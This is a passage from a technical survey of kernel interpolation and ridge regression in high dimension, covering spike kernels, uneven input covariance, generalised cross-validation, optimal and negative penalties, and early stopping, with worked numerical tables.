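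For kernels, the theorem requires d/2 < q < 3d/4, the same range as Buchholz's. (Karhadkar and colleagues also treat norms based on p-th powers of the derivatives, for which the range is d/p to 1.5d/p.) Below d/2, functions in the space may not have well-defined values at single points. The upper limit appears to be a limitation of the proof. Random samples contain some pairs of inputs much closer together than n^(−1/d), and the bumps at such pairs have very large squared norms. When q is 3d/4 or more, the variance of these squared norms becomes infinite, which makes their average harder to control. The argument gives no reason to think that smoother kernels are safer, and the experiments with the Gaussian kernel suggest the opposite.

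*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for functions that need not fit the labels exactly, as long as their training error is below σ² by a fixed fraction. In the same range of q, with Gaussian noise, any such function has an excess error of at least a constant times σ², unless its norm is much larger than the interpolant's. This covers kernel ridge regression with too small a penalty and gradient descent stopped too late, so stopping just short of interpolation does not restore convergence.

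The interpolant's slopes are even less accurate than its values. Yang measured the error as Σ (ĉᵢ − cᵢ)²/λᵢ^r, where ĉᵢ is the fitted coefficient and r lies between 0 and 1. At r = 0 this is the usual excess error, and larger values of r give more weight to errors in rapidly varying functions. With a Sobolev norm, r > 0 corresponds to measuring errors in derivatives, possibly of fractional order. Under the eigenvalue and eigenfunction conditions of Li and colleagues, and provided the target has a finite norm of this kind, Yang proved that the error is at least of order σ²n^(ar−ε) for any ε > 0, so it tends to infinity for every r > 0. If the eigenfunctions can be more sharply peaked, the theorem rules out a vanishing error only when r exceeds a positive threshold. Anyone who needs the fitted function's derivative has a stronger reason to avoid interpolation than someone who needs only its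 values.

### Adding narrow spikes to the kernel

The geometric argument fails if the interpolant can return to the true function within a very short distance on either side of a noisy label. Under an ordinary kernel, such a narrow spike has a large norm, so minimizing the norm discourages it. Haas and colleagues therefore changed the norm by designing kernels that combine a smooth part with a narrow spike.

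To see how this works, take a smooth kernel k and add λ·s(x, x′), where s equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls to almost zero over a distance much shorter than the typical gap between training points. The spike has the same effect as the high degrees of an inner-product kernel in high dimension: it adds a ridge to the kernel matrix and almost nothing to the similarities at a typical new input. The prediction is then approximately

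k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y,

which is ridge regression with the smooth kernel, although the fit still passes through every label.

For example, 10,000 random inputs in a unit square are typically 0.005 from their nearest neighbours. If each spike has a radius of 0.0005, the spikes together cover less than 1% of the square, so a new input almost always falls outside them.

Beaglehole and colleagues proposed a version of the same idea. They took a Laplace kernel on a circle and added a copy of it that was 50 times narrower, and the resulting interpolant resembled the ridge fit. Mallinar and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the added kernel is non-zero only when the two inputs are identical. Haas and colleagues proved that a sequence of such kernels can interpolate noisy data in a fixed dimension and still converge at the best possible rate.

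"Mind the Spikes" concludes that whether overfitting is benign depends on the smoothness of the interpolant, not the dimension. Benign overfitting requires large derivatives near the training points, and a suitable kernel can produce them in any dimension. In high dimension, the high-degree part of an inner-product kernel already produces them when n is well between two thresholds. In low dimension, standard kernels have no such part, so the statistician must add one.

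Interpolating with this kind of kernel still requires choosing a penalty, because the height of the spike plays the role of λ and has to suit the noise level and the sample size. The spike's width must also shrink as n grows, so a single fixed kernel of this kind is not enough. The example shows that an exact fit can predict well in low dimension, but it does so because of the underlying ridge regression.

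### How slowly the dimension can grow

The regimes of fixed dimension and n ≍ d^γ leave a large gap between them, since d can grow more slowly than any power of n. Medvedev and colleagues studied this gap for inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere. All their results assume that the spectral formula is exact.

They first asked whether tuning the bandwidth could rescue the Gaussian kernel in fixed dimension. The outcome depends on how the bandwidth compares with n^(−1/(d−1)), the typical gap between points on the sphere:

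- If the bandwidth is much wider than the gap, the error tends to infinity.
- If it is much narrower, the error stays finite but is no better in the limit than that of always predicting zero.
- If the two are comparable, the error is finite, and it is worse than that of predicting zero unless the noise is small relative to the target.

The error does not tend to zero in any of the cases. It is an open question whether the interpolant can have lower error than the zero prediction when the noise is small.

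For growing dimension, they bounded the cost of noise using only the counts of functions by degree. Let L be the last threshold below n and U the next one above it, both as running totals. If the kernel's total weight is bounded, then

variance ≤ σ² · [1/((1 − L/n)(1 − n/U)) − 1].

The bound is small when n differs from both thresholds by a large factor. When d is a fixed power of n, neighbouring thresholds differ by a factor of order d, so many values of n between them meet this condition, and the bound agrees with the earlier rates for n ≍ d^γ.

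If d grows only like log₂ n, the ratio between neighbouring thresholds stays bounded, so n cannot be far from both. With d = 20 and n = 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million), the thresholds are 834,900 and 2,877,875, which differ by a factor of 3.4. For a class of inner-product kernels whose eigenvalues are not too small, Medvedev and colleagues proved that the excess error at this growth rate stays above a constant multiple of σ². Logarithmic growth is therefore too slow for benign overfitting with these kernels, but the theorem does not determine whether the overfitting is tempered or catastrophic.

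They proved that a Gaussian kernel with fixed bandwidth can overfit benignly if d grows slightly faster, like exp(√log n), which is still slower than any power of n. This regime also removes the polynomial barrier. Because log n/log d increases without limit, the interpolant can eventually learn polynomials of every degree, whereas with n ≍ d^γ it never learns any above degree ℓ.

The theorem covers a sequence of sizes that starts with d = 4 and n = 16, then d = 16 and n = 65,536, then d = 256 and n = 2⁶⁴. The paper's explicit bound for the whole sequence puts the variance below 0.2σ² at the second size. This bound can't hold for every fixed bandwidth. In 16 dimensions the threshold for degree 6 is 69,768, just above n = 65,536. For the kernel e^t, which is a Gaussian kernel on the sphere, the spectral formula gives a variance of about 1.9σ² at this n. The variance tends to zero further along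 the sequence, where the sizes fall well between thresholds, but by then n is far larger than any dataset.

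## Predicting the error for uneven and real data

The thresholds near d, d² and d³ come from counting functions as if every direction of the input mattered equally, but real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the variation lies in a few broad patterns. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) measured an effective dimension of only about 9 for CIFAR-5m, a collection of more than five million small synthetic images with 3,072 pixel values each.

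### What replaces the dimension

Suppose the coordinates are the principal directions of the data, which are uncorrelated and listed from widest to narrowest. A common model takes Gaussian inputs whose variances vⱼ are proportional to j^(−a) and add up to 1. Isotropic data has a = 0, and a larger a means more uneven data. There are two standard effective dimensions:

r = Σ vⱼ / v₁ = Σ j^(−a)

R = (Σ vⱼ)² / Σ vⱼ².

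Both r and R equal d when a = 0. For large d, r grows like d^(1−a)/(1−a) if a is below 1, grows like log d if a = 1, and stays bounded if a is above 1. The value of 9 for CIFAR-5m is R. The table gives r and R for d = 1,000.

| a | r | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 236 | 904 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 510 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 34 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The kernel's spectrum follows from the variances. Write the kernel as k(x, x′) = Σ hₘ⟨x, x′⟩^m. (Because the variances add up to 1, there is no need to divide by d.) Expanding ⟨x, x′⟩^m gives one term for each product of m coordinates, with repeats allowed. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, proved that each product has an eigenvalue of order

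hₘ · m! · vᵢvⱼ⋯ (m factors),

with upper and lower constants that do not depend on d. Rizzi and colleagues sharpened this for polynomial kernels. They proved that the ratio of the eigenvalue to this expression tends to 1 whenever R tends to infinity, which includes every a up to 1. For e^t, hₘ·m! is 1 at every degree, so the eigenvalue is simply the product of the variances.

On isotropic data, this gives blocks of equal eigenvalues, each about d times smaller than the last. Uneven data spreads out each block until neighbouring blocks meet. With a = 0.25, d = 1,000 and the kernel e^t, the smallest linear eigenvalue is 42 times the largest quadratic one, the smallest quadratic eigenvalue is 7.5 times the largest cubic one, and the smallest cubic eigenvalue is only 1.3 times the largest quartic one. The gap between degrees m and m + 1 closes once a(m + 1) reaches 1. Wortsman and Loureiro conclude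 that any a above 0 leaves only finitely many gaps.

### Lower peaks in the same places

Sharp drops in the spectrum cause the peaks, but Rizzi and colleagues proved that for a below 1 the variance still peaks when n is comparable to d, d², d³ and so on, even though the gaps close. The eigenvalues of different degrees overlap for only a small minority of functions. With 1,000 directions, for example, the variances of the 500 with the highest indices differ by a factor of at most 2^a. Most degree-m eigenvalues therefore still lie within a constant factor of d^(−m), and the interpolant begins to fit most of the corresponding functions at about the same sample size as on isotropic data.

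The spread within that constant factor is what lowers the peak. For large d, a typical degree-m eigenvalue is

hₘ · m! · d^(−m) · (1 − a)^m · e^(at),

where t is a sum of m independent exponential variables with mean 1. When a = 0, all the eigenvalues are equal. As a grows they spread out, so fewer of them are near the effective ridge at any one sample size. The built-in ridge is the same as before.

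Putting these eigenvalues into the effective-ridge equation gives the height of the peak. The table shows the highest variance near the second threshold for the kernel e^t, cut off at a high degree because the theorem requires a polynomial.

| a | Highest variance | Sample size at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41σ² | 0.72d² |
| 0.5 | 0.31σ² | 0.64d² |
| 0.75 | 0.17σ² | 0.44d² |

The peak tends to zero as a approaches 1. The valleys between peaks also become shallower, but only when a is above ½. For n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the isotropic rate has a term n/d^(ℓ+1) for the noise in the spikes. Above a = ½, this term is raised to the power (1 − a)/a, which makes it larger. At a = 0.75, the power is ⅓. With d = 1,000 and n = d^1.5, the term rises from 0.03 to 0.32, ignoring constants, so little of the valley remains.

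Rizzi and colleagues checked the variance by fitting pure noise with a degree-4 polynomial kernel and no ridge. When n was proportional to d^0.7, the variance fell at the predicted rate as d grew. When n was proportional to a whole-number power of d, the variance settled at the predicted constant.

### Signal in the widest directions

The bias changes more than the variance. The largest degree-m eigenvalue is of order r^(−m), so the interpolant can learn the corresponding function from about r^m samples. When a < 1, r^m is of order d^(m(1−a)), whereas on isotropic data the number of samples needed is of order d^m.

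Whether this helps depends on where the target's energy lies. Rizzi and colleagues assume that the coefficient on a product of coordinates i, j, … is proportional to (i·j⋯)^(−ω). If ω is above ½, nearly all the energy lies in products of the first few coordinates, and learning the whole degree-m component takes about d^(m(1−a)) samples. If ω is below ½, the energy is spread over so many directions that learning still takes about d^m. For example, with a = 0.25 and slightly fewer than d² samples, the interpolant has learned the quadratic part of a target with ω above ½, which needs only about d^1.5 samples, whereas on isotropic data it would have learned only the linear part.

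The table shows the size of the effect in one example, with d = 1,000, the kernel e^t and the target (z² − 1)/√2, where z is one coordinate rescaled to variance 1. It gives the sample size at which the interpolant recovers half of the target's amplitude, which happens when the effective ridge equals the target's eigenvalue.

| Input variances | Direction of the target | Samples to recover half |
|---|---|---|
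| Equal | Any | 470,000 |
| a = 0.5 | Widest | 3,500 |
| a = 0.5 | Narrowest | 1,200,000 |

So unevenness reduces the required sample size by a factor of more than 100 if the target depends on the widest direction, but more than doubles it if the target depends on the narrowest.

It also separates the fall in bias from the variance peak, which coincide on isotropic data. With a = 0.5, the interpolant recovers half of the well-aligned signal with 3,500 samples, where fitting noise adds about 0.2σ² to the error. The second variance peak comes near 640,000 samples, when the interpolant starts to fit hundreds of thousands of quadratic functions unrelated to the target. On isotropic data, a fall in bias can hide a variance peak. No such fall accompanies the peak here, so it may still show up in the excess error even though it is lower.

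### Strongly uneven inputs

When a is above 1, the effective dimension r stays bounded however large d becomes, and the problem behaves like one in fixed dimension. The kernel's eigenvalues then decay at about the same rate as the input variances. Rizzi and colleagues found that the ridgeless variance levels off at a constant multiple of (a − 1)σ² as n grows. This is tempered overfitting, without peaks or valleys, and it depends on a in the same way as in the earlier calculation for power-law spectra. With a fixed positive ridge, the variance instead falls to zero at a rate of about n^(−(1−1/a)).

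The bias again depends on ω. It falls steadily as a power of n when ω is above ½. When ω is below ½, the interpolant fails to learn components of degree γ or higher, where n ≍ d^γ, and a fixed ridge delays learning further, so that learning components of degree m takes about d^(ma) samples.

### How far the theorems reach

These results cover Gaussian inputs, polynomial kernels of finite degree and variances that follow an exact power law, in the limit of large d. Reaching that limit can require a very large d, because at a = 0.75 even r grows only like d^0.25. The bias formulas also use the target's coefficients on the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are not known exactly for uneven data. To treat a target that depends on one direction, as in the worked case, Rizzi and colleagues assume that Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under a Gaussian distribution, can replace the eigenfunctions.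 They support this with numerical evidence but state it as a conjecture.

Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025), in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*, studied whether the high-degree part of the kernel matrix still acts like a multiple of the identity for Gaussian inputs with any covariance and n ≍ r^q. They proved that the kernel matrix is close to a polynomial kernel matrix of degree at most ⌊4q/3⌋ plus a multiple of the identity. The previous general limit on the degree was ⌊2q⌋, and the limit on the sphere is ⌊q⌋. They also proved that, for targets that depend on a few directions, the bias is at least the error of the best polynomial of degree ⌊4q/3⌋, with or without a ridge, which rules out learning anything above degree 2 at q = 1.5.

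The factor 4/3 comes from the varying lengths of Gaussian inputs. A degree-4 Hermite polynomial of the scaled inner product averages to zero over pairs of inputs only if every input has the same length. In isotropic data, the variation in length leaves an average of order 1/d. An average shared by all the entries of an n × n matrix produces an eigenvalue n times as large, which is n/d in this case. The kernel's degree-4 term has a further factor of d^(−2), which reduces the eigenvalue to n/d³. Degree 4 is therefore negligible only when q is below 3, rather than below 4 as on the sphere. For isotropic Gaussian data, Kaushik and colleagues recover the limit ⌊q⌋ by treating the length and direction of each input separately. They leave open whether a similar approach works for uneven data.

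### Predicting the curve from the covariance

Karkada and colleagues turned the eigenvalue formula into a procedure for real datasets. Its inputs are the data covariance, the kernel's formula and a sample of labelled examples.

1. Find the principal directions of the inputs and their variances.
2. Expand the kernel in powers of ⟨x, x′⟩, as if every input had the same typical length.
3. Take the eigenvalues to be the products of variances given above. Take the eigenfunctions to be products of Hermite polynomials in the rescaled principal coordinates.
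4. Estimate the target's coefficient on each polynomial from the labels, and count whatever remains as noise.
5. Insert the eigenvalues and coefficients into the effective-ridge formulas for any n.

In step 4, Karkada and colleagues used 30,000 polynomials and 80,000 labelled examples. On exactly Gaussian data the polynomials would be uncorrelated, and a simple average would give each coefficient. On real images they are slightly correlated, so simple averages count some of the signal twice. The researchers used the Gram–Schmidt process, working from low degrees to high, to remove the correlations. The procedure needs a large labelled sample to predict results for smaller ones, so it doesn't save labels, but one set of coefficients works for every kernel.

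They tested it on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The kernels were the Gaussian, the Laplace and two kernels derived from infinitely wide ReLU networks. Some targets were artificial polynomials of the image data, and others were real distinctions, such as vehicles versus animals or even versus odd digits. The predicted curves closely matched the measured test errors, including the constants as well as the rates. The procedure also predicted how many ImageNet images the Laplace kernel needed to reduce the squared error on different polynomials to 0.5. When they modelled the same images as isotropic, the predictions were clearly wrong.

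They identified three causes of failure:

- **A narrow kernel.** If the bandwidth is not much larger than the spread of the data, high degrees are no longer small corrections to low ones. On one synthetic dataset, the predicted eigenvalues failed once the bandwidth fell to about the standard deviation of the widest direction.
- **A low effective dimension.** The Laplace and ReLU kernels depend on the lengths of the inputs in a way that step 2 ignores. Predictions for the Laplace kernel were usually good when R was at least 20. The Gaussian kernel had no such requirement.
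- **Inputs that are far from Gaussian.** Agreement worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST, and was worst on a table of mushroom characteristics.

The second problem affected the image experiments. To raise R for the Laplace and ReLU kernels, Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances of the images and rescaled every image to the same length. Without the rescaling, the Laplace predictions for real labels were poor. The successful predictions for these kernels were therefore for altered images, which are closer to the sphere than the originals.

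These experiments also don't test interpolation, because every fit used a ridge of 0.001. One experiment used a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 10 on inputs of length 1. The kernel's total weight above degree 1, which acts as a built-in ridge, is only about 0.00005, so the explicit ridge was about 20 times larger.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed tested the effective-ridge formulas on real images at λ = 0. They fitted up to 20,000 MNIST images with two Gaussian kernels and a neural tangent kernel. They estimated the eigenvalues and target coefficients numerically from 25,000 images instead of assuming a form for the eigenfunctions. They report excellent agreement between the predicted error and the average error over 50 random training sets. This approach avoids the Gaussian assumption, but in a similar test by Karkada and colleagues, the predictions worsened as the training set approached the size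 of the matrix used to estimate the spectrum.

### Estimating the error from the training set

Generalised cross-validation needs neither a spectrum nor a separate test set. It starts from leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes each training point in turn, refits, and measures the error at the removed point. For the interpolant there is no need to refit, because the error at point i is exactly

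(K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

Generalised cross-validation replaces each diagonal entry (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ by the average diagonal entry, tr(K⁻¹)/n, a change described in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). The mean squared error is then

n · yᵀK⁻²y / (tr K⁻¹)².

In the two-point example from the first section, the similarity is 0.9. If both labels are 1, yᵀK⁻²y is 0.554 and tr K⁻¹ is 10.53, so the formula gives 2 × 0.554/10.53² = 0.01. This is the correct leave-one-out error, because a fit to either point alone predicts 0.9 at the other and misses by 0.1. With labels 1 and −1, each prediction misses by 1.9, and the formula gives the correct squared error of 3.61.

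The usual version of the formula divides the training error by (1 − tr(S)/n)², where S = K(K + λI)⁻¹ is the matrix that turns labels into fitted values. At λ = 0 the training error and the divisor are both zero. For positive λ, the residuals are λ(K + λI)⁻¹y and the divisor is the square of λ·tr((K + λI)⁻¹)/n. The factors of λ² cancel, so the ratio tends to the limit given above as λ → 0. The weights K⁻¹y therefore contain information about an interpolant's test error even though all its residuals are zero.

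In the spectral calculation, tr(S) is close to Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + ν), so the effective-ridge equation implies that tr((K + λI)⁻¹) is close to 1/ν. At λ = 0, one can therefore estimate the effective ridge as 1/tr(K⁻¹) without knowing the kernel's eigenvalues.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved that the estimate is close to the test error under the same conditions as their error formula, uniformly over a range of ridges that includes zero. Most other proofs concern linear models. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) is one of these, but it allows the true function to be non-linear. *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (2026) gives an error of order n^(−1/2), but only for ridges bounded away from zero. It cites a 2021 consistency proof that covers zero and some negative ridges but gives no rate.

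The estimate is less reliable near interpolation. *More Than a Toy* (2022) tested it with kernels taken from real neural networks, over many sample sizes and ridge penalties. In most cases, the predictions were nearly perfect for large penalties and slightly off for small ones. The estimate can also fail when the training points are not drawn independently. *ROTI-GCV* (2024) shows that it is biased for a class of rotationally symmetric designs that allows dependence between samples, and the bias does not disappear in large samples. At λ = 0, the formula fails if K is singular, which happens when two inputs are identical or when a linear kernel has more training points than dimensions.

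The estimate includes the noise in the test label, so subtracting σ² gives the excess error. It also applies only to the current sample size. Computing it on random subsets of the data traces the error curve up to n, but cannot show whether a peak lies just beyond n, which requires the spectrum.

### Are there several peaks in natural data?

The clear examples of multiple descent come from synthetic inputs, usually with kernels whose weights fall steeply from one degree to the next. Whether a standard kernel can produce several peaks on natural data is an open empirical question. The image experiments do not settle it, because MNIST labels contain little noise and the tests on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet used a ridge.

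The theory suggests that the peaks will be weak or absent. An effective dimension of 9 allows only small gaps between degrees, and strongly uneven inputs produce a flat variance curve. One could easily test this by running the label-free variance calculation from the first section on an image dataset at a series of sample sizes and checking whether the variance rises and falls more than once.

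## Deciding whether to add a penalty

Most kernels already have a built-in ridge. Whether an explicit penalty would help depends on how that ridge compares with the total ridge that minimises the error.

### The best penalty at a threshold

Near the threshold for degree k, the fit performs ridge regression on N(d,k) coefficients, with relative ridge ζ = (λ + μ_{>k})/μₖ and effective noise σ² + F_{>k}. Suppose every coefficient has an equal share of the target's degree-k energy Fₖ. In a direction where 𝐐ₖ has eigenvalue x, missed signal and fitted noise together add

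[Fₖζ² + (σ² + F_{>k})x] / (x + ζ)²

to the error, apart from a factor of 1/N(d,k). The derivative with respect to ζ is

2x[Fₖζ − (σ² + F_{>k})] / (x + ζ)³,

which is zero at the same ζ for every x. The best relative ridge is therefore the effective noise divided by the signal,

ζ = (σ² + F_{>k})/Fₖ,

and it does not depend on n. In terms of the explicit penalty, this means

λ = μₖ(σ² + F_{>k})/Fₖ − μ_{>k}.

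If the built-in ridge μ_{>k} is larger than the first term, the best λ is negative and any positive penalty raises the error.

The table applies this rule to the kernel e^t at degree 2, where μ₂ tends to 0.5 and μ_{>2} to 0.218. The sample size is n = N(d,2) and the signal energy is F₂ = 1. The errors come from Hu and Lu's limiting formula and exclude the energy above degree 2, which no penalty can recover here.

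| Effective noise | Best λ | Interpolant's error | Error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.44 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The gains are small because the built-in ridge of e^t is already roughly right. Using λ = 0.28 when the effective noise was only 0.25 would raise the error from 0.41 to 0.49. A penalty matters far more when the built-in ridge is tiny. At the third threshold in Hu and Lu's example, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.007 lowers the error from 2.8 to 0.6.

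Away from a threshold, the best single λ is a compromise between several degrees, and the effective-ridge formulas give its value. The next table shows the result for e^t with d = 30, n = 2,000 and the earlier target with energies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| σ² | Interpolant's error | Best λ | Error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.184 | −0.04 | 0.178 |
| 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.06 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.6 | 0.37 |

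With σ² = 1, the threshold rule gives λ = 1.8 for degree 2 and 0.7 for degree 3, and the best λ lies between these values. Practitioners seldom know the energies, but they can choose λ using held-out data or generalised cross-validation.

### Negative penalties

A fit with a negative λ no longer interpolates. Its values at the training points are y − λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, which overshoot the labels. The negative λ partly cancels the built-in ridge and lets the fit recover more of the signal.

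*A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) describes the limits of using a negative penalty in linear regression on a fixed set of features. The problem has a unique solution only while λ is above minus the smallest eigenvalue of the features' sample covariance matrix. Within that range, a negative penalty enlarges coefficients most in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which are also the most exposed to noise. For a kernel, K + λI must stay positive definite. In the example with 2,000 points, the smallest eigenvalue of K should be about 0.07, so there is little room below λ = −0.04.

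Theorists have studied the sign of the best penalty mainly in linear models. After other researchers found that negative penalties were best on some real datasets, Wu and Xu (2020) gave theoretical grounds for them in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best penalty as dσ²/‖β‖² minus an implicit ridge, which has the same form as the rule above.

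Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, found broader conditions. When the test data resemble the training data, the best penalty is never negative if n exceeds d, the inputs are isotropic, or the coefficients are evenly spread. It can be negative if d exceeds n, the signal lies mostly in high-variance directions, and the noise is low. The negative λ found above for isotropic inputs is consistent with these conditions because a kernel acts like a linear model with far more features than training points, and a low-degree target lies in the features with the largest eigenvalues.

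A change in the test data can also change the sign of the best penalty. In an experiment on MNIST, Patil and colleagues removed some digits from the test set but not from the training set. The best penalty, with the loss divided by n, was 1.03 for the full test set, 0 without the digits 3 and 4, and −0.48 without 2, 3 and 4. Cross-validation on the training data would not detect such a shift.

### Tuning removes the peaks

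Substituting the best ζ into the threshold formula simplifies the excess error to

F_{>k} + (Fₖ/2)·[1 − ψ − ζ + √((1 − ψ − ζ)² + 4ζ)],

where ψ = n/N(d,k) as before. This expression falls steadily as ψ increases, so the tuned fit has no peak at any threshold.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved the corresponding result for linear regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs. It holds for every n and d, without taking a limit. The best penalty is dσ²/‖β‖² at every sample size, and with this penalty the expected excess error is

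E Σ σ²/(gᵢ² + dσ²/‖β‖²),

where g₁, …, g_d are the singular values of the data matrix. Adding a training point cannot lower any singular value, so no term in the sum can grow.

For the linear example in the first section, with d = 1,000, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the best penalty is λ = 10. The table gives the limiting errors.

| n | No penalty | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
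| 990 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The penalty makes almost no difference far from the threshold, but cuts the error tenfold at n = 990.

Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that the error never rises with n when the penalty is larger than the best value. In this model, a peak is therefore a reliable sign that the penalty is too small, but a penalty can also be too small without producing a peak. For e^t at degree 2, for example, a positive λ lowers the error whenever the signal-to-noise ratio is below about 2.3, but a peak appears only when the ratio is below 0.58.

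The guarantee depends on the noise being the same for every input. Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample with two coordinates. With probability 0.98, the input is (1, 0) and the label is 1. Otherwise, the input is (0, 1) and the label is 20 or −20 at random. The best achievable expected test error rises from less than 8.157 with one training point to more than 8.179 with two, because the large penalty needed for the noisy coordinate harms the estimate for the clean one.

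They also tried Gaussian inputs with 15 wide directions and 15 narrow ones. Without a penalty, the error peaked near n = 15 and n = 30. Tuning the penalty removed both peaks, although the best penalty now changed with n. They conjectured that tuning removes the peaks for Gaussian inputs with any covariance. Patil and colleagues report that Patil and Du proved this in 2023 for a wide class of input distributions, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. However, Patil and colleagues show that for every fixed penalty λ, more data raises the error at some noise levels. They expect similar results for kernels when n is proportional to d.

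The evidence beyond these models is experimental. When Nakkiran and colleagues classified clothing images with 500 random features, tuning the penalty removed the peak in test error that otherwise appeared as n grew. In convolutional networks, it removed most of the peak that appeared as width increased.

### Plateaus that remain after tuning

Some papers use "multiple descent" for a different pattern, which tuning cannot remove. *Optimal Rate of Kernel Regression in Large Dimensions* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve for data on the sphere and targets whose norm in the kernel's space is at most 1.

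We can find this error by asking which degrees are worth estimating. These targets satisfy the source condition with s = 1, so by the earlier comparison of signal energy with estimation cost, estimating the degree-j coefficients pays only if γ is above 2j. Let p be the integer part of γ/2, the highest degree worth estimating. The error is then of order

d^(p−γ) + d^(−(p+1)),

where the first term is noise in the degree-p coefficients and the second is the energy left at degree p + 1. The table omits constants and logarithms.

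| γ | Error as a power of d | Error as a power of n | Value at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d^(−1) | n^(−0.50) | 0.01 |
| 3 | d^(−2) | n^(−0.67) | 0.0001 |
| 3.5 | d^(−2) | n^(−0.57) | 0.0001 |
| 4 | d^(−2) | n^(−0.50) | 0.0001 |
| 5 | d^(−3) | n^(−0.60) | 0.000001 |

The exponent of n oscillates, which is the "multiple descent" in the paper's title figure and discussion, but at a fixed d the error never rises. It falls between γ = 2 and 3, stays level until γ = 4, and then falls again. On a plateau, more data does not improve the rate until there is enough to estimate the next degree. The lower bound is for the hardest target in the class, so the error could be smaller for an easier one.

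*Optimal Rates of Kernel Ridge Regression under Source Condition in Large Dimensions* (2024) finds the same behaviour for ridge regression at every smoothness s > 0, with plateaus whose length depends on s. Zhou and colleagues extended this result to kernels that are products of one kernel per coordinate, including the Gaussian kernel with Gaussian inputs. Their proof uses only the eigenvalues, which again fall in blocks, and does not require hypercontractivity.

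### When early stopping does better

Lu and colleagues reached the optimal rate with early stopping instead of a ridge. Gradient descent started from zero and stopped at time t leaves a fraction exp(−λᵢt) of the i-th coefficient unfitted. Ridge regression leaves a fraction ν/(λᵢ + ν) unfitted, which falls much more slowly as λᵢ increases. A ridge large enough to suppress noisy high-degree coefficients therefore also shrinks the low-degree ones noticeably.

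For a target with s = 2 and n = d², the constant function has an eigenvalue and energy of order 1. The d linear functions have eigenvalues of order 1/d and a total energy of only d^(−2), so they are not worth learning. With an effective ridge ν well above 1/d, noise in the linear coefficients adds about 1/(d³ν²) to the error, and shrinking the constant adds about ν². The best ν gives an error of order d^(−1.5). Stopping training after a time proportional to log d recovers nearly all of the constant, and noise in the linear coefficients then adds only about (log d)²/d³. The error is about d^(−2), ignoring logarithmic factors. At d = 100, the rate is 0.001 with the ridge and 0.0001 with early stopping.

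Saturation is the failure of ridge regression to benefit fully from a smooth target. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* that early stopping on the sphere achieves the optimal rate, up to logarithms, for every s > 0. Ridge regression misses that rate for some ranges of γ whenever s > 1, even with the best penalty. Zhou and colleagues found the same threshold, s = 1, for product kernels. In fixed dimension, saturation begins only at s > 2.

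The difference may be small in practice, because targets this smooth are nearly constant in high dimension. In the example above, subtracting the average label before fitting would remove most of the problem. At larger γ, though, the same shrinkage also affects the linear part.

### When a better-suited kernel makes interpolation worse

Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) showed in *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation* that a kernel well suited to the target can need more of a penalty than a less suitable one. They studied convolutional kernels whose patches are windows of q neighbouring coordinates. The inputs were uniform on the hypercube and the target was a product of the first few coordinates. A small window builds in the strong assumption that only nearby coordinates interact, which is correct for this target.

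The table applies their rates to the target x₁x₂ with n ≍ d² and a noise variance of order d^(−0.6).

| Window size q | Signal missed by interpolant | Noise fitted by interpolant | Total error with best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| d^0.8 | d^(−0.4) | d^(−0.8) | d^(−0.4) |
| d^0.6 | d^(−0.8) | d^(−0.8) | d^(−0.8) |
| d^0.3 | d^(−1.4) | d^(−0.7) | d^(−0.95) |

Shrinking the window size q from d^0.8 to d^0.6 reduces the interpolant's error because it recovers more of the signal. At q = d^0.3, nearly all of the error comes from fitting noise, and a ridge penalty gives a better convergence rate. Smaller windows increase the error from noise because the kernel has fewer high-degree functions over which to spread the noise. Successive thresholds in the sample size n differ by a factor of about q instead of d, so n is within a factor of about √q of a threshold, and the error from noise is at least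 of order σ²/√q.

Aerni and colleagues also examined the training error of the best ridge fit. With small windows, the error approaches σ², so the model fits almost none of the noise. With large windows, the error stays below σ² by a fixed fraction. The best model then fits some of the noise, because a ridge penalty large enough to prevent this would lose too much signal.

The same pattern appeared in neural networks. On 200 synthetic images of circles and crosses, a fifth of them with wrong labels, networks with small filters did much better when training stopped early, and those stopped at the best point did not fit the wrong labels. With large filters, stopping early made no difference. On satellite images, training on rotated copies encouraged rotational invariance, and adding just the 180° rotation was enough to make interpolation harmful.

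### Rare large errors

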